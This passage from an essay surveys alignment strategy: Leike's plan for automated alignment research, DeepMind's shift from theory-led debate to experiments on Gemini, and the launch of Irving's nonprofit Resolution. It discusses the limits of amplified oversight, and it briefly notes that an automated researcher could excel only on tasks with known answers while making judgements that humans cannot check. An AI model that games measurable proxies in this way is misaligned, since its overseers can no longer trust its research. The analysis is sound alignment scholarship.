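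Leike thinks developers don't need to solve this first. In his view, they only need a model that does alignment research as well as they do and that they trust to do it. People could follow the model's work because it would be in their own field, and the model could then take on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. By the end of 2025, Claude was already writing almost all of the research code on his team.

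He admits that automated alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, but lists ways around this. Researchers can measure progress in several areas, and for oversight methods they use the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. Models that lack good research taste could try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments.

Researchers can calculate the measure he mentions, how much of a gap a method recovers, only on tasks where they know the right answers. An automated researcher could therefore become very good at oversight on those tasks and make no progress on the others. A reader of the essay pointed out that even a well-defined research job involves dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which odd result to mention. Developers cannot check these judgements separately, because they occur at every stage of the work. Repeating an experiment also won't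 reveal mistakes that all copies of a model share.

So Leike's strategy still needs amplified oversight, but it gives the overseer a narrower job, which is to judge alignment research produced by a model of about human ability. This is easier than judging a superintelligence, and Leike may be right that experts can do it for a while. But Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case for a similar situation, and they found several parts of the argument missing.

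### How DeepMind's priorities have moved

In 2024, amplified oversight was the first of three "big bets" that DeepMind's team listed for the previous eighteen months. The others were interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and testing models for dangerous capabilities. Shah and colleagues gave similar space to theory and experiments on debate, and expected the theory to guide the experiments. They wanted to improve on doubly-efficient debate with a protocol in which the work depends on the length of an argument that an AI could check, which may be far shorter than one a human could check. If they found one, they expected it to influence which protocols they tested.

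They were probably thinking of prover-estimator debate, which they published in 2025. It has had little visible influence of that kind so far, since the critic in the August 2026 training experiment gave no probabilities for sub-claims.

Another part of the 2024 plan seems to have changed. The team intended to train language models to judge more like people before training the debaters, but the published experiment used a smaller Gemini model as a fixed judge. By training the debaters first, the team got useful results sooner but left largely unaddressed the weakness it had blamed for its 2024 results.

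According to Shah and Farquhar, by July 2026 most of the amplified oversight team's effort was going into experiments with debate, and the share was growing. They still described the theoretical work as progress on obfuscated arguments. But amplified oversight was no longer among the highlights of the wider team's work, which were preserving readable chains of thought, the company's framework for severe risks, and technical planning.

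The wider team has moved further towards working on the Gemini models that Google releases. It used to prefer conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence, and avoided Gemini's day-to-day problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. A newer area called Deep Alignment now works closely with the Gemini teams. Its projects include studying which stages of training give a model its safety properties, and training models on artificial documents to instil good principles.

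Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for the change. The models that will greatly speed up AI research are probably similar enough to current ones that progress on alignment will carry over. Choices made now, such as having models reason in readable language, may persist in later systems. And if progress is very fast, models that are almost ready today will drive AI research, so aligning them is urgent.

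None of these reasons contradicts Irving's claim about superintelligence. Shah and Farquhar, like Leike, want to align the models that will do the next stage of research, and they expect lessons from current models to apply to those models. Theory-first researchers can accept this and still ask who will check the research those models produce. DeepMind's answer would have to include amplified oversight, so its lower profile in the 2026 summary is slightly surprising. However, the summary covers what the team considered worth reporting, not how many people work in each area.

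Interpretability research changed in a similar way. In 2024, the team concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that people can understand. When these mostly failed to help with practical tasks, the researchers moved most of their effort elsewhere and began to judge projects by measured results. The turn away from theory-led debate is therefore part of a broader preference for methods the team can test on real models now.

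### Where theory-led work continues

DeepMind still does theoretical work. Brown-Cohen co-wrote three theoretical papers on debate that appeared or were corrected in 2026, and another part of the team proves theorems about what competent agents must know about the world. So Irving's remark that AI companies do hardly any theory is too strong for DeepMind, although it may be fair relative to how much the companies spend on experiments. He thinks they neglect theory because experiments have worked so well in machine learning for decades. He accepts that they may be right, but wants someone to work on theory in case they are wrong.

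He is now doing so himself. In June, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a group working on alignment theory, had founded a nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks after the launch, Irving, its chief scientist, announced a new name, Resolution, in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, because a company that verifies software had already launched as Sequent.

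Resolution said in its launch statement that the experimental programmes at AI companies were unlikely to provide confidence in advance that superintelligence will go well. It wants to provide more of that confidence through theoretical and experimental projects, any of which may fail, in areas including scalable oversight, complexity theory and learning theory. It also studies personas, the clusters of related traits that models pick up from human writing. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes funding of $108 million, with another $52 million if hiring goes well and Resolution needs the computing power.

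Much of this money will pay for AI systems to do research. Irving argues that theory is easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof and an AI system can learn from the result. The mathematical results of 2026 make this plausible. But a checked proof can still rely on a definition that doesn't capture the intended concept, as happened with the original definition of stability.

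Irving's description of success allows for this. Resolution would identify an obstacle to an oversight protocol and prove that one algorithm overcomes it while another fails. It would then test both in small experiments and ask an AI company to try the better one at full scale. Irving has also called for more debate experiments with people and for datasets designed to elicit obfuscated arguments. These would be especially useful to DeepMind, whose maths problems were not chosen to elicit them.

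Some of Resolution's own researchers doubt they have enough time. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* introduces a group that studies concepts such as trust and the foundations of game theory. Its author expects this work and most other AI safety research to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon, and considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority.

Research on human overseers has also moved out of DeepMind, since Rishub Jain, first author of the fact-checking study, left in 2026 to found Sampura Research. DeepMind's latest debate experiment used only a language model as judge, so the company may now depend on outside groups to find out whether people can judge the debates.
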